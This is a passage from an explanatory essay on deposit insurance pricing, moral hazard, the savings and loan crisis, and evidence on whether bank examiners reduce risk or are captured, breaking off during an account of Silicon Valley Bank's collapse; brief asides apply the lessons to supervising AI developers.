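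Uninsured depositors who could see the loans would ask for $110 if the loans succeeded, to make up for getting only $80 if they failed. The owners would then receive $5 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $2.50 on average, and would prefer the safe loans. Fischel, Rosenfield and Stillman (1987), in *The Regulation of Banks and Bank Holding Companies*, likewise argue that an uninsured bank that adds a very risky loan must consider whether its deposits will cost more, while a bank that pays a fixed premium for full insurance need not.

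In practice, the government often protects more than the insured deposits. The FDIC handled about half of the 668 bank failures between 1934 and 1983 by helping another bank take over the failed one, which usually protected deposits above the insurance limit too. In 1984 it rescued Continental Illinois, one of the largest banks in the country, and protected its uninsured creditors. The government protected uninsured depositors again in 2023. Fischel and his co-authors see an unavoidable trade-off in any insurance scheme, because protecting more creditors reduces runs but leaves fewer creditors with a reason to watch the bank. Tarullo adds that banks can count on the discount window when they run short of cash, which further weakens the penalty for imprudence.

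However, moral hazard varies in strength. The FDIC lost only about $160 million, net of recoveries, in its first 46 years, although it charged cautious and reckless banks the same rate. One likely reason is that bank owners had more to lose than their capital. Throughout those years the law limited entry into banking and the interest banks could pay for deposits. Fischel and his co-authors call this a government-enforced cartel, and describe it as relatively stable through the 1960s, after which new competitors weakened it. The cartel made a bank's licence valuable, and a bank that failed lost its licence. In the example, the owners would choose the safe loans if their licence were worth more than $10 in future profits.

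### The guarantee as a put option

The example has only two outcomes, whereas a real bank's assets can end the year at almost any value. The economist Robert Merton found a way to price the insurer's promise in this more general case. He noticed that it resembles a put option, a contract that lets its holder sell something at a fixed price, whatever it is worth at the time. If an insured bank's assets fall below its debts, the owners can in effect hand the assets to the insurer and leave it to pay the debts in full. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, could therefore use the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published four years earlier for pricing options:

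*G* = *D* × *N*(−*d*₂) − *V* × *N*(−*d*₁)

*d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*D*) + σ²*T*/2] / (σ√*T*), and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*

*G* is the value of the guarantee today. *V* is the market value of the bank's assets, and *D* is today's value of its insured debts, which is the payments it has promised, discounted at the interest rate on a riskless loan. *T* is the number of years until the insurer next checks the bank and settles up. σ is the volatility of the assets, roughly the size of a typical percentage change in their value over a year. ln is the natural logarithm, and *N*(*x*) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is less than *x*. The first term is the insured debt multiplied by the probability that the bank becomes insolvent, adjusted for the price investors put on risk. The second term subtracts what the assets are worth in those cases, since the insurer keeps them.

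For the same bank, with *V* = 100, *D* = 95 and *T* = 1, a volatility of 5 per cent gives a *d*₁ of about 1.051 and a *d*₂ of about 1.001. The probability of insolvency is then about 16 per cent, and the guarantee is worth 95 × 0.1584 − 100 × 0.1467, or about $0.39. If volatility is 10 per cent, the probability rises to about 32 per cent and the guarantee is worth 95 × 0.3217 − 100 × 0.2867, or about $1.89, almost five times as much.

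| Volatility of assets | Owners' capital of $5 | Owners' capital of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $0.39 | $0.03 |
| 10 per cent | $1.89 | $0.71 |

More capital reduces the value of the guarantee, much as a larger deductible does in car insurance. But a bank with $10 of capital and risky assets still costs the insurer more than one with $5 and safer assets, so the insurer cannot value its guarantee from the bank's capital alone.

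The formula also gives a reason to examine banks often. Volatility and time enter it only through the product σ√*T*, so cutting the interval between checks to a quarter has the same effect as halving the volatility. If the insurer checks the riskier bank after three months, its guarantee for those months is worth $0.39. The insurer saves less over the year than this suggests, because it must then give another guarantee for the next three months. But before doing so, it can demand more capital or close the bank.

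Bennett, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued in 1984 that if the authorities closed every bank the moment its capital ran out, the remaining assets would cover the deposits, and in theory nobody would need an insurance fund. In practice they close banks late, because a bank's solvency depends on what its loans are worth, which is a matter of judgment until someone sells them. At the time, the FDIC also could not close a bank it thought insolvent. It had to wait for the state or federal agency that had chartered the bank to act, and that agency would not have to pay the bank's depositors.

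Merton's method has become standard, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The method still fits banks imperfectly. Its formula treats bank assets as if they could gain value without limit, like shares, but a borrower who prospers repays only what he owes. It also requires the market value and volatility of assets that rarely trade. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

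### Supervision as part of the price

The FDIC's 1935 premium, one-twelfth of 1 per cent of deposits, was well below the cost of past losses. In 1981 the economists Stephen Buser, Andrew Chen and Edward Kane argued that the insurer deliberately sets its fee below the value of the cover, so that banks will want to join, and then takes back part of the difference through supervision. The restrictions and interference that a bank accepts are an implicit premium on top of the fee. Osterberg (1992) cites the 1981 paper as a rationale for combining underpriced insurance with regulation of bank capital.

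A bank will accept this arrangement if

*B* > *F* + *S*

where *B* is the value of the benefits to the bank, *F* is the fee, and *S* is the cost of being supervised, including any profits that supervisors stop it from making. Suppose our bank would run at 10 per cent volatility if nobody stopped it, and examiners can hold it to 5 per cent. The benefit without supervision is $1.89. The fee at the 1935 rate is about $0.08. Supervision takes away $1.50 of the guarantee's value, and suppose that dealing with examiners costs another $0.10 in staff time. The bank pays $1.68 in all and is still $0.21 better off, so it joins. The insurer expects to lose $0.31 a year on it, compared with $1.81 if it charged the same fee and never sent an examiner.

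If the insurer charged $0.39, the full value of the cover for a supervised bank, the total cost would rise to $1.99 and the bank would stay out. This is why the theory needs a low fee. A real bank would tolerate a higher fee than the bank in this example, because insured depositors feel safe, so they trust the bank more and accept less interest. An AI developer has no depositors to reassure, so the government would have to offer it some other benefit.

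*S* consists of a $1.50 transfer and $0.10 of staff time. When examiners stop a bank from gambling, its owners lose $1.50 and the insurance fund saves the same amount. The staff time benefits nobody directly, and is worth spending only because it makes the fund's saving possible. Examiners can also stop a bank from making a good loan that merely looks risky, and then the owners lose while the fund gains little or nothing.

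Safe banks also bear the fee and the nuisance. A bank with $5 of capital and a volatility of 2 per cent would pay $0.18 in fees and staff time for a guarantee worth less than a cent. Osterberg observes that when every bank pays the same fee rate, safe banks subsidise risky ones. If joining were really optional, the safest banks would have the strongest reason to leave.

The idea that banks accept supervision in exchange for a guarantee did not begin with option theory. Posner, Black and Miller (1978), in *An Approach to the Regulation of Bank Holding Companies*, treated the government as a kind of lender to banks, entitled to set conditions as any private lender would. Bennett worked out the comparison in detail. People who buy a company's long-term bonds cannot withdraw their money when its condition gets worse, so their contracts include covenants that limit its dividends and new debt.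 If the company breaks a covenant, the bondholders can renegotiate or declare it in default. Bank capital requirements and limits on loans to insiders protect the insurer in the same way. When a bank breaks the rules, the FDIC can examine it more often, which Bennett compares to raising its premium.

A covenant is useful only if the lender enforces it, and Bennett thought the FDIC rarely did. Banks bore the inconvenience of regulation as an implicit premium for their insurance, but the FDIC got little safety in return. Between 1966 and 1983 it began proceedings to end a bank's insurance about six times a year, while its problem list averaged 284 banks. It let the United American Bank of Knoxville, Tennessee, keep opening branches after concluding that the bank was in danger of failing. The bank and its affiliates failed in early 1983, at a probable cost to the insurance fund of up to $220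 million, more than the fund's total net losses over its first 46 years.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations were specialised mortgage lenders with their own insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation. Their troubles began with interest rates, before deregulation had given them much chance to gamble. They had lent at fixed rates for up to thirty years, using deposits that savers could soon move elsewhere. When market rates rose steeply in the late 1970s, their old mortgages became worth far less than they had lent. Mutual savings banks were in the same position, and Bennett writes that by 1980 they were substantially insolvent as an industry with their assets valued at market prices.

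In 1980 Congress raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 and began to remove the ceilings on deposit interest rates. A weak institution could then attract insured money from across the country by offering slightly higher interest than its rivals. In 1982 Congress let savings and loans make a wider range of loans, and many of these institutions moved into commercial property, which they knew little about. Their supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, lowered the capital requirement from 5 to 4 per cent in 1980 and to 3 per cent in 1982. It also accepted accounting methods that made insolvent institutions look sound, and it examined them less often as they grew.

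Moral hazard is most extreme when an institution has no capital left. If our bank's assets fall to $95, safe loans leave its owners with nothing, so almost any gamble is better for them. Many savings and loans grew quickly, lent to property developers in Texas and elsewhere, and lost heavily when property prices fell in the mid-1980s.

By then examiners could see that many institutions were insolvent, but the insurer could not afford to close them. To close an institution that owes $100 million more than it owns, the insurer must find $100 million at once, while leaving it open costs nothing until later. Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, argued that the industry's unrecognised losses were preventing the insurers from disciplining or taking over insolvent institutions. The savings and loan insurer was insolvent by 1987. Congress gave it some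 money to continue, then abolished it two years later. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, of the FDIC, later estimated that the crisis cost about $153 billion in total, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

The original losses came from rising interest rates, not moral hazard. Savings and loans had borrowed short-term and lent long-term, and government rules had pushed them into fixed-rate mortgages. But insurance let the insolvent ones keep raising money, which they spent badly under weak supervision. Commercial banks had the same $100,000 of cover and also failed in large numbers in the 1980s. Their failures nearly exhausted the FDIC's reserves, according to a Cato Institute paper, but did not require taxpayers' money. The banks generally had more capital and closer supervision, which fits the moral hazard theory, though they also held fewer long-term mortgages.

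In a 2002 paper, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache looked for the same pattern in 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found that banking crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance. The effect was larger where coverage was more generous, where governments had deregulated interest rates, and where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. The comparison may exaggerate the harm, because countries with fragile banks have more reason to adopt insurance, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this. They also counted crises without weighing them against the runs on individual banks that insurance prevented, so their results don't show that a country should abolish insurance. But the findings are consistent with the American experience that insurance is most dangerous when nobody is able or willing to restrain the banks.

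### Charging riskier banks more

If the problem is that a bank pays the same premium however much risk it takes, the obvious remedy is to charge by risk. Charging the bank $0.39 at low volatility and $1.89 at high volatility would remove the bank's reason to gamble, and examiners could stop disputing its loans.

In 1991 Congress told the FDIC to move to risk-based premiums. Osterberg thought the first schedule was an improvement but would correct only a little of the mispricing. Then the fund recovered, and in 1995 and 1996 the FDIC almost eliminated premiums for most banks, as Shaffer (1997) describes in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*. For a while, accepting supervision was nearly all that most banks had to do in return for their insurance. Shaffer estimated that letting rates vary with the size of the fund might cost the industry over $1 billion a year more than keeping them steady.

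An insurer that charges risk-based premiums still needs to examine banks, because it has to find out how risky a bank is before it can set the premium. Today's premiums depend partly on examiners' ratings. Fischel and his co-authors doubted whether a single government agency would gain enough from the extra staff and information to justify the cost, although private insurers evidently gain enough.

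The bank can also change its risk after the insurer has set the price. If it pays $0.39 in January and doubles its volatility in February, it gets about $1.50 of cover free until the next assessment. Bondholders have the same problem and could in theory solve it by charging a rate that allows for the worst the company might do. Bennett explains that this rate might be so high that nobody would issue bonds, so bondholders also use covenants. An insurer would also be reluctant to charge the full price to a bank close to failure, because the charge might cause it to fail.

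### Private insurers as supervisors

Some critics want the government out of deposit insurance altogether. O'Driscoll's *Deposit Insurance in Theory and Practice*, from the late 1980s, proposed moving to private insurance, in the hope that insurers with their own money at stake would control banks' risks better than officials did. Wallison's *A Proposal for Removing Government Agencies from Supervising or Insuring Banks* (2024) is the most detailed recent version, based on a plan he first published in 1990. He points out that before 1913 the banks' own clearinghouses monitored their members and could expel reckless ones.

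In Wallison's scheme, private firms would bid each year to monitor a bank. Groups of other banks would then bid to insure its deposits, and would charge more if the bank looked risky or had hired a weak monitor. If one disaster threatened to take more than a set share of an insuring bank's capital, all the other banks would help to pay. A bank that could find no monitor or no insurer would have to close. Wallison thinks the insurers would have learned promptly of problems like Silicon Valley Bank's and would probably have raised its premium.

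This has some advantages over the present system. The insurers would lose their own money if they ignored a warning, while examiners do not, and several monitors would compete where there is now usually one agency. But each bank would choose and pay its own monitor. Wallison accepts that most banks would pick the lowest bid or the one with the fewest demands, and relies on the insurers to punish a poor choice. The insurers would also be the bank's competitors. A bank that hesitates to email its secrets to the Comptroller would presumably be even more reluctant to have a monitor report its weaknesses to rivals, who could put it out of business by declining to insure it.

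Private insurers are also likely to run out of money when people need them most, because banks tend to fail together. Fischel and his co-authors were somewhat reassured by private mortgage insurance, which had survived despite the same problem, but several mortgage insurers collapsed or stopped writing new policies after house prices fell in 2007. In Ohio, a privately run fund insured some of the state's savings and loans until March 1985, when the failure of one member, Home State Savings Bank, exhausted it. Depositors ran on the others, and the governor closed about 70 institutions. Wallison would back the insurance with the capital of the whole banking industry, about $2.26 trillion in early 2023, far more than Ohio's fund had. In a general crisis, though, the insuring banks would be losing capital at the same time as the banks they insured.

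## Does examination make banks safer, and do examiners stay independent?

The insured bank in the earlier example joined the scheme on the assumption that examiners could halve the volatility of its assets. Real examiners' effect on volatility is hard to measure because they spend the most time at banks that are already in trouble. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that the frequency and length of examinations more than doubled as a bank approached failure. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had faced a public enforcement action beforehand, compared with 35 per cent of banks that did not fail.

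Weak banks tend to be examined more closely, so a simple comparison of closely and lightly examined banks would make examination look harmful. Researchers have therefore looked for banks that received more or less examination for reasons that had little to do with their health.

### Big banks in small districts

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016; revised version published 2020) finds such a reason in the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which date from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. The Reserve Bank in each district supervises the bank holding companies based there. At the end of 2014, the largest holding company had assets of $2.6 trillion in the New York district and $26 billion in the St Louis district. A bank with $20 billion would therefore be among the most important in St Louis but fairly minor in New York.

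Time records from 2006 to 2014 show that supervisors spent at least twice as many hours on the top five or so banks in each district as those banks' size, complexity, performance and supervisory rating would predict. The researchers matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared how they did from 1991 to 2014.

At the top-ranked banks, the share of loans in default or close to it was about half a percentage point lower than at the matched banks, a reduction of a quarter. Their return on assets was about as high but varied only 60 per cent as much. That is not far from the halving in our example, although the example concerned asset values rather than earnings. Most of the difference between the two groups appeared in downturns. Some estimates showed the closely watched banks growing about half a percentage point more slowly, but the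 difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate calculation, Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours had roughly the same benefit as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

The comparison leaves out the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank elsewhere resembles them. The biggest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. Failures were also too rare to analyze, so the study measures risk rather than failure itself. Being the leading bank in a region may also be an advantage in itself, if it attracts better managers or more loyal customers. The results held when the researchers also matched banks on past profits and stock market value, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations.

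It is also unclear what the supervisors did with the extra hours. The top-ranked banks did not receive more supervisory findings than the others. Frequent questions from outside may strengthen a bank's own risk managers in their arguments with loan officers.

### Two supervisors for five states

The savings and loan crisis was a harsher test, because one region lost nearly all its supervisors at once. Until 1983, a regional office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loans, or "thrifts", in five states, including Texas. Texans had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, but an Arkansas senator had blocked the move. The office moved a few years after the senator's death, officially because Dallas had a better airport.

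The office moved within months and offered its staff meagre relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the head. Most of those who stayed were clerical workers. The two remaining field supervisors were responsible for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

Kandrac and Schlusche used this episode as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), a working paper later published as an article in 2021. They measured the change in risky investments at federally chartered thrifts in the district and subtracted the change over the same period at federally chartered thrifts elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. For example, if risky investments had grown by 6 per cent of assets in the district and 1 per cent elsewhere, they would attribute the difference of 5 per cent of assets to the loss of supervision.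 They counted commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and investments in subsidiaries as risky because thrifts had little experience of them.

| Measure | Change relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky investments as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | 15 to 21 per cent more growth |
| Reported capital as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
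| Capital without accounting devices | Down about 1 percentage point |

These thrifts had raised their reported capital with items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which would not absorb losses if their loans went bad. A regulator who looked only at reported capital would have thought the thrifts were getting safer.

The oil boom in Texas and its collapse do not seem to explain the thrifts' additional risk-taking. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Commercial banks in the same region, chosen to resemble the thrifts but overseen by different supervisors, showed no such change. The thrifts' additional risk-taking also stopped in early 1986, when the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the gap in supervision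 caused 24 extra failures and cost the insurer about $5.4 billion.

This is the best evidence that supervision reduces risk, because nobody chose the district for the condition of its thrifts. But the conditions were extreme, since many thrifts had new lending powers and very little capital to lose. The episode shows that leaving such firms almost unsupervised is dangerous. It is much weaker evidence of what a well-staffed agency would gain by sending one more examiner to a healthy bank.

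### More frequent and stricter examinations

Rezende and Wu (2014), in *Effects of Banking Supervision*, studied how often banks are examined, which is closer to the choices agencies usually face. Smaller banks in good condition are allowed a longer interval between examinations. Banks just above and just below the size limit should differ little except in how often examiners visit, so a sudden difference in performance at the limit is probably due to the visits. This method is called regression discontinuity. According to Hirtle and colleagues, the banks examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits.

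It is surprising that more government inspection would raise profits, though examiners may keep a bank from making bad loans. The method measures the effect only for banks near the limit, which were small. It can also give misleading results if cautious or well-connected banks deliberately stay on one side of the limit.

Examiners can also be stricter without coming more often. Correia and colleagues studied state-chartered banks where federal and state agencies take turns leading examinations. Early in the 2007–2009 financial crisis, some of these banks happened to be due for a federal examiner, who was likely to be stricter. The difference in strictness lasted, because supervisors soon became so busy that they concentrated on the banks they had already identified as troubled.

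Banks assigned to the stricter examiner were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, in a sample where only 3.4 per cent of banks failed. Strict examiners made banks admit losses and pay smaller dividends, and they closed insolvent banks about a year sooner, so the higher failure rate does not mean that they made banks weaker. When these banks failed, the FDIC's losses were about 9 per cent lower relative to their assets, a large saving given that an average failure costs it 23 per cent of assets. The number of bank failures is therefore a poor measure of supervision, since a lenient supervisor can keep it low for years by leaving insolvent banks open.

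Strictly supervised banks also lent less during the crisis, including to businesses that seldom defaulted. But Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that banks increased their lending to small businesses by about 10 per cent after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave them stricter supervisors. The increase was concentrated in banks that had plenty of capital, particularly those that changed how they were run. A bank that is short of capital must lend less when an examiner makes it recognise a loss, while a bank with capital to spare can act on the criticism and continue lending. If this explanation is right, strict supervision does the least harm to lending when it begins before a crisis.

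### What examiners learn

None of these studies shows that examiners know more than a careful reader of published accounts. Examiners might reduce risk simply because bankers behave better when watched. This matters for the exchange because banks let examiners see their private records on the assumption that the records contain information the public cannot get.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tried to measure what examiners add. They collected 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023, and built a model to predict each confidential rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and market data. The model explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings. If it predicted a 2.2 and the examiner gave a 3, the 0.8 difference might reflect something the examiner learned inside the company.

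Examiners' grades differed more from the predicted grades when examiners could learn more about the company. The gap was 0.027 of a grade larger when they visited than when they worked remotely, and 0.033 smaller when they were based at least 50 miles away. Both differences are small, about an eighth and a seventh of the average gap. The effect of visiting came almost entirely from privately held companies, and was small at companies with publicly traded shares, which disclose more and have analysts following them.

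After a rating one grade worse than predicted, a company's assets fell by 5.9 per cent and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. This shows that ratings affect companies' behaviour, but not that they are accurate. A poor rating brings restrictions, so a company would probably cut back even if the examiner were mistaken. An unexpectedly good rating was followed by slightly more bad loans, which suggests that some examiners had been too generous.

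The unexplained part of a rating also depends on who the examiner is. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners were consistently tougher than others, whichever company they rated. Compared with the model, ratings were most lenient during the financial crisis and strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the rules. The leniency during the crisis doesn't fit the researchers' description of examiners as relaxing in good times and tightening after bad ones. Examiners may have been reluctant to make things worse for struggling banks, or the banks' figures may have deteriorated faster than examiners could revise their ratings.

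On the other hand, the model probably understates what examiners contribute. It uses the previous rating, which is confidential and reflects what earlier examiners found. Some of what looks predictable therefore comes from private information that those examiners gathered.

More direct evidence comes from corrections to banks' published accounts. Correia and colleagues found that banks, especially troubled ones, were much more likely to revise a financial statement just after an examination. These revisions could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. Investors and depositors had been reading accounts that overstated the bank's capital until an examiner insisted on a correction. The researchers also found that CAMELS ratings strongly predict failure within a year, but this is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate because the supervisors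 who give them also help decide when a bank closes.

### Capture or leniency?

An examiner who knows a bank well enough to correct its accounts may also come to see things as its managers do. Capture occurs when an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Leniency alone doesn't prove capture, though critics often infer it. An examiner can also be lenient because she is overworked, because she expects the local economy to recover, or because the bank's condition justifies it. Showing capture requires evidence that the bank's influence caused the leniency.

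The clearest evidence of leniency comes from banks that alternate between federal and state examiners, because both agencies rate the same bank within a short time. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones. The researchers attributed the leniency to state examiners giving more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, having fewer resources. They found no evidence of one common form of capture, in which examiners go easy on banks in the hope of working for them.

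An agency can also have a reason to please banks even if its examiners do not. A bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, and the supervisor then loses the bank's fees. In a 2011 study described by Hirtle and colleagues, Marcelo Rezende found that banks that switched between state and national charters typically got a better rating from their new supervisor. We would expect this if agencies compete for banks, but also if banks tend to switch when their old supervisor has been unusually harsh.

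Evidence about individual examiners' independence comes mostly from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, for a candid assessment of why its supervisors had not anticipated the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. They said that colleagues deferred to bankers, that the search for consensus weakened conclusions, and that people were afraid to contradict their superiors. Some used the word "capture". The report was confidential until the commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

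The testimony is strong evidence that people inside the institution believed capture was happening, but it does not show how many decisions capture changed. The staff's fear of contradicting superiors is a separate problem from deference to banks, since an examiner with no sympathy for a bank might still keep quiet to avoid trouble with her boss.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011, when it was hiring specialists to strengthen its supervision, and worked on the team overseeing Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded some 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in 2014. In one excerpt, her team's leader calls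 a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", and the team then raises it with Goldman rather gently.

The recordings show deference as it happened, which makes them better evidence than a recollection. But they come from one examiner in a dispute with her employer, and were made over several months at a single firm. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her for her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. The team leader may have been too polite, and Segarra's finding may also have gone too far. If a deal is legal, an examiner has limited grounds for stopping it, although the team leader could have asked harder questions.

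In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Comptroller's office protects itself against capture. The auditors wanted the office to document its decisions more fully and manage conflicts of interest better. Because they were examining safeguards, their review shows that capture could have gone unnoticed, but not that it occurred. The evidence of capture therefore comes mainly from Beim's interviews and Segarra's recordings, both from one Reserve Bank within about three years. The statistical evidence of leniency covers far more banks but doesn't establish a motive.

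### Keeping examiners at a distance

Agencies can make capture less likely without first proving that it happens, but most of the remedies cost them some knowledge of the bank.

The simplest way to keep examiners independent is to rotate them, so that nobody stays with one bank long enough to become attached to it. A newcomer is also more likely to question something her predecessor stopped noticing. But she must first learn how the bank works, and its managers will know far more than she does for a year or more. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in a November 2025 speech published by Mondo Visione that examiners' experience takes time to build and is hard to replace.

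The emergency examinations of 1986 suggest that examiners new to an institution can still achieve a lot. The borrowed staff knew nothing about the thrifts they were sent to, yet the growth in risky lending stopped. That may be because the problems were obvious after two years of neglect. A newcomer can see that a thrift has put much of its money into half-built offices, but might miss a subtle weakness in a large bank's trading models.

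Alternating between agencies is a stronger form of rotation, since the new examiner also has a different employer. It limits how long one lenient agency can overlook a problem. But Kandrac and Schlusche cite the work on alternating examiners as evidence that a bank with a lenient supervisor puts off correcting its faults until a stricter one arrives. A bank that knows the schedule can also plan around it.

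A cooling-off period is meant to keep examiners from going easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. Under a law that took effect in 2005, a senior examiner must wait a year before working for a bank she has recently overseen. She can still join a competitor immediately, so the law does little to reduce a general wish to be well regarded in the industry. A longer or broader ban would do more, but it would also discourage bankers from becoming examiners, and bankers often know where a bank might hide a loss. Ambition also may not make examiners lenient, since an examiner might impress a future employer by finding problems that others had missed.

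Agencies can also move resident examiners out of the bank and have them visit as needed, so that they spend more time with their colleagues and less with the people they oversee. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite research by Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, who found that banks took more risk after nearby supervisory offices closed. Their own results suggest that distance matters less at companies with publicly traded shares. The banks with resident teams are among the largest and mostly belong to such companies, so agencies might be able to withdraw these teams without weakening supervision much. However, Beyhaghi and colleagues compared visits with remote examinations, not with resident teams, and a team that has spent years inside a bank may learn things that a visitor would not.

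Finally, specialists can examine one issue at many banks at the same time. If one bank values its property loans more generously than nine others, its managers cannot easily persuade the specialists that everyone does it that way. The specialists also have little reason to feel loyal to any one bank. This method sacrifices less knowledge than the other remedies, because knowing a bank's competitors partly makes up for what the specialists don't know about the bank itself. But they may miss a weakness that arises from how one bank's businesses fit together, and a mistake that all ten banks make will look normal. The method also needs enough similar firms to compare, which would limit its use in an industry with only a few, such as frontier AI development.

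### Who can tell whether an examiner is doing well?

Tarullo thinks much of the threat to an examiner's judgment comes from the agency, while all these remedies assume it comes mainly from the bank. The government sends examiners because outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, but the examiners' superiors then find it hard to judge the examiners. Congress and the public likewise find it hard to judge the heads of the agencies.

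The examiner who found stale land valuations at a bank that lends heavily to developers reports to a superior who has not read the loan files. He cannot easily tell whether she saved the bank or bothered it for nothing if she raises the alarm and it survives, or whether a better examiner would have noticed the problem if she says nothing and it fails three years later. He can tell whether she completed and documented every step in the manual, so he is likely to supervise her by checking that.

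The examiner then has good reason to spend her time on things she can document. She can easily and safely criticise an incomplete policy manual, but a suspicion that the bank's whole strategy is unsound is hard to prove, and she may have to defend it against both the bank's managers and her own. According to Tarullo, procedures meant to control examiners can in this way discourage the judgment that justifies having examiners, while burdening banks with unnecessary demands. This would explain why bankers complain that examiners are fussy while critics complain that they are timid, and both complaints could be right.

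The argument also changes how we should read the evidence on capture. Beim's interviewees were afraid of contradicting their superiors, and a cooling-off period would not address that fear. Documenting more decisions, as the Government Accountability Office advised, would make favours to a bank easier to detect, but could also give examiners another reason to prefer what is easy to document. In Segarra's dispute, her superiors may have been protecting Goldman, or they may have been unwilling to defend a judgment that Goldman was sure to contest.

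Agencies have a good reason for their procedures. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, which means that banks in the same condition get different treatment. A manual makes ratings more consistent. It can restrain examiners who are merely harsh or lenient, but it may just as easily restrain one who has noticed a real problem, and her superiors often can't tell at the time which kind of examiner she is.

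Tarullo relies partly on case studies of banks that failed in 2023, and he warns against reading too much into them. His claim about incentives is plausible, but nobody has tested it as carefully as Kandrac and Schlusche tested the effect of losing supervisors. If he is right, supervision will occasionally fail badly even under officials who want it to be strict. He expects small reforms to help only a little, and thinks the agencies' best hope may eventually be to use AI in supervision, as banks increasingly do to manage their own risks.

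## Why did supervision not prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the first of the failures that Tarullo studied, collapsed on 10 March 2023 after more than twenty years under Federal Reserve supervision. Examination records normally stay secret, but in April 2023 the Federal Reserve released SVB's ratings, letters and internal memos, along with a review of its own conduct. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to that review points out that staff wrote it in less than seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) in September. Together, these documents give a month-by-month account of what examiners knew and did.

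### A bet on low interest rates

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. A start-up typically raises several years' money at once and spends it gradually, so these customers kept large balances at the bank and borrowed relatively little. Their deposits grew rapidly during the technology boom of 2020 and 2021, and SVB's assets rose from almost $70 billion in 2019 to $209 billion at the end of 2021.

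The bank put much of the money into Treasury bonds and mortgage bonds backed by government agencies. Its holdings of securities rose from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, and many of them would not mature for more than five years. The borrowers were very unlikely to default, but the bonds would lose value if interest rates rose.

Suppose a bank pays $100 for a bond that returns $1.50 a year for ten years and then repays the $100. If similar new bonds begin to pay $4 a year, nobody will give $100 for the old one. Its price falls to the value of its remaining payments at the new rate:

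1.50/1.04 + 1.50/1.04² + … + 101.50/1.04¹⁰ ≈ $79.72

The owner has lost about $20, which is today's value of an extra $2.50 a year for ten years. Now suppose a bank with $100 of assets holds $45 of these bonds and has $8 of capital.

| | Bonds at cost | Bonds at market price |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $45.00 | $35.90 |
| Cash and loans | $55.00 | $55.00 |
| Owed to depositors | $92.00 | $92.00 |
| Capital | $8.00 | –$1.10 |

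The rise in rates has used up the bank's capital, although every borrower is still paying. But its accounts may still show the figures in the left-hand column. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) explains that a bank may record a bond at cost if it intends to hold it to maturity, and give the market value in a footnote. If it sells some of these bonds early, it must revalue the rest at market value. SVB recorded most of its bonds at cost. Its footnotes showed a loss on them of $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 and $15.2 billion a year later, when SVB's capital was $15.5 billion.

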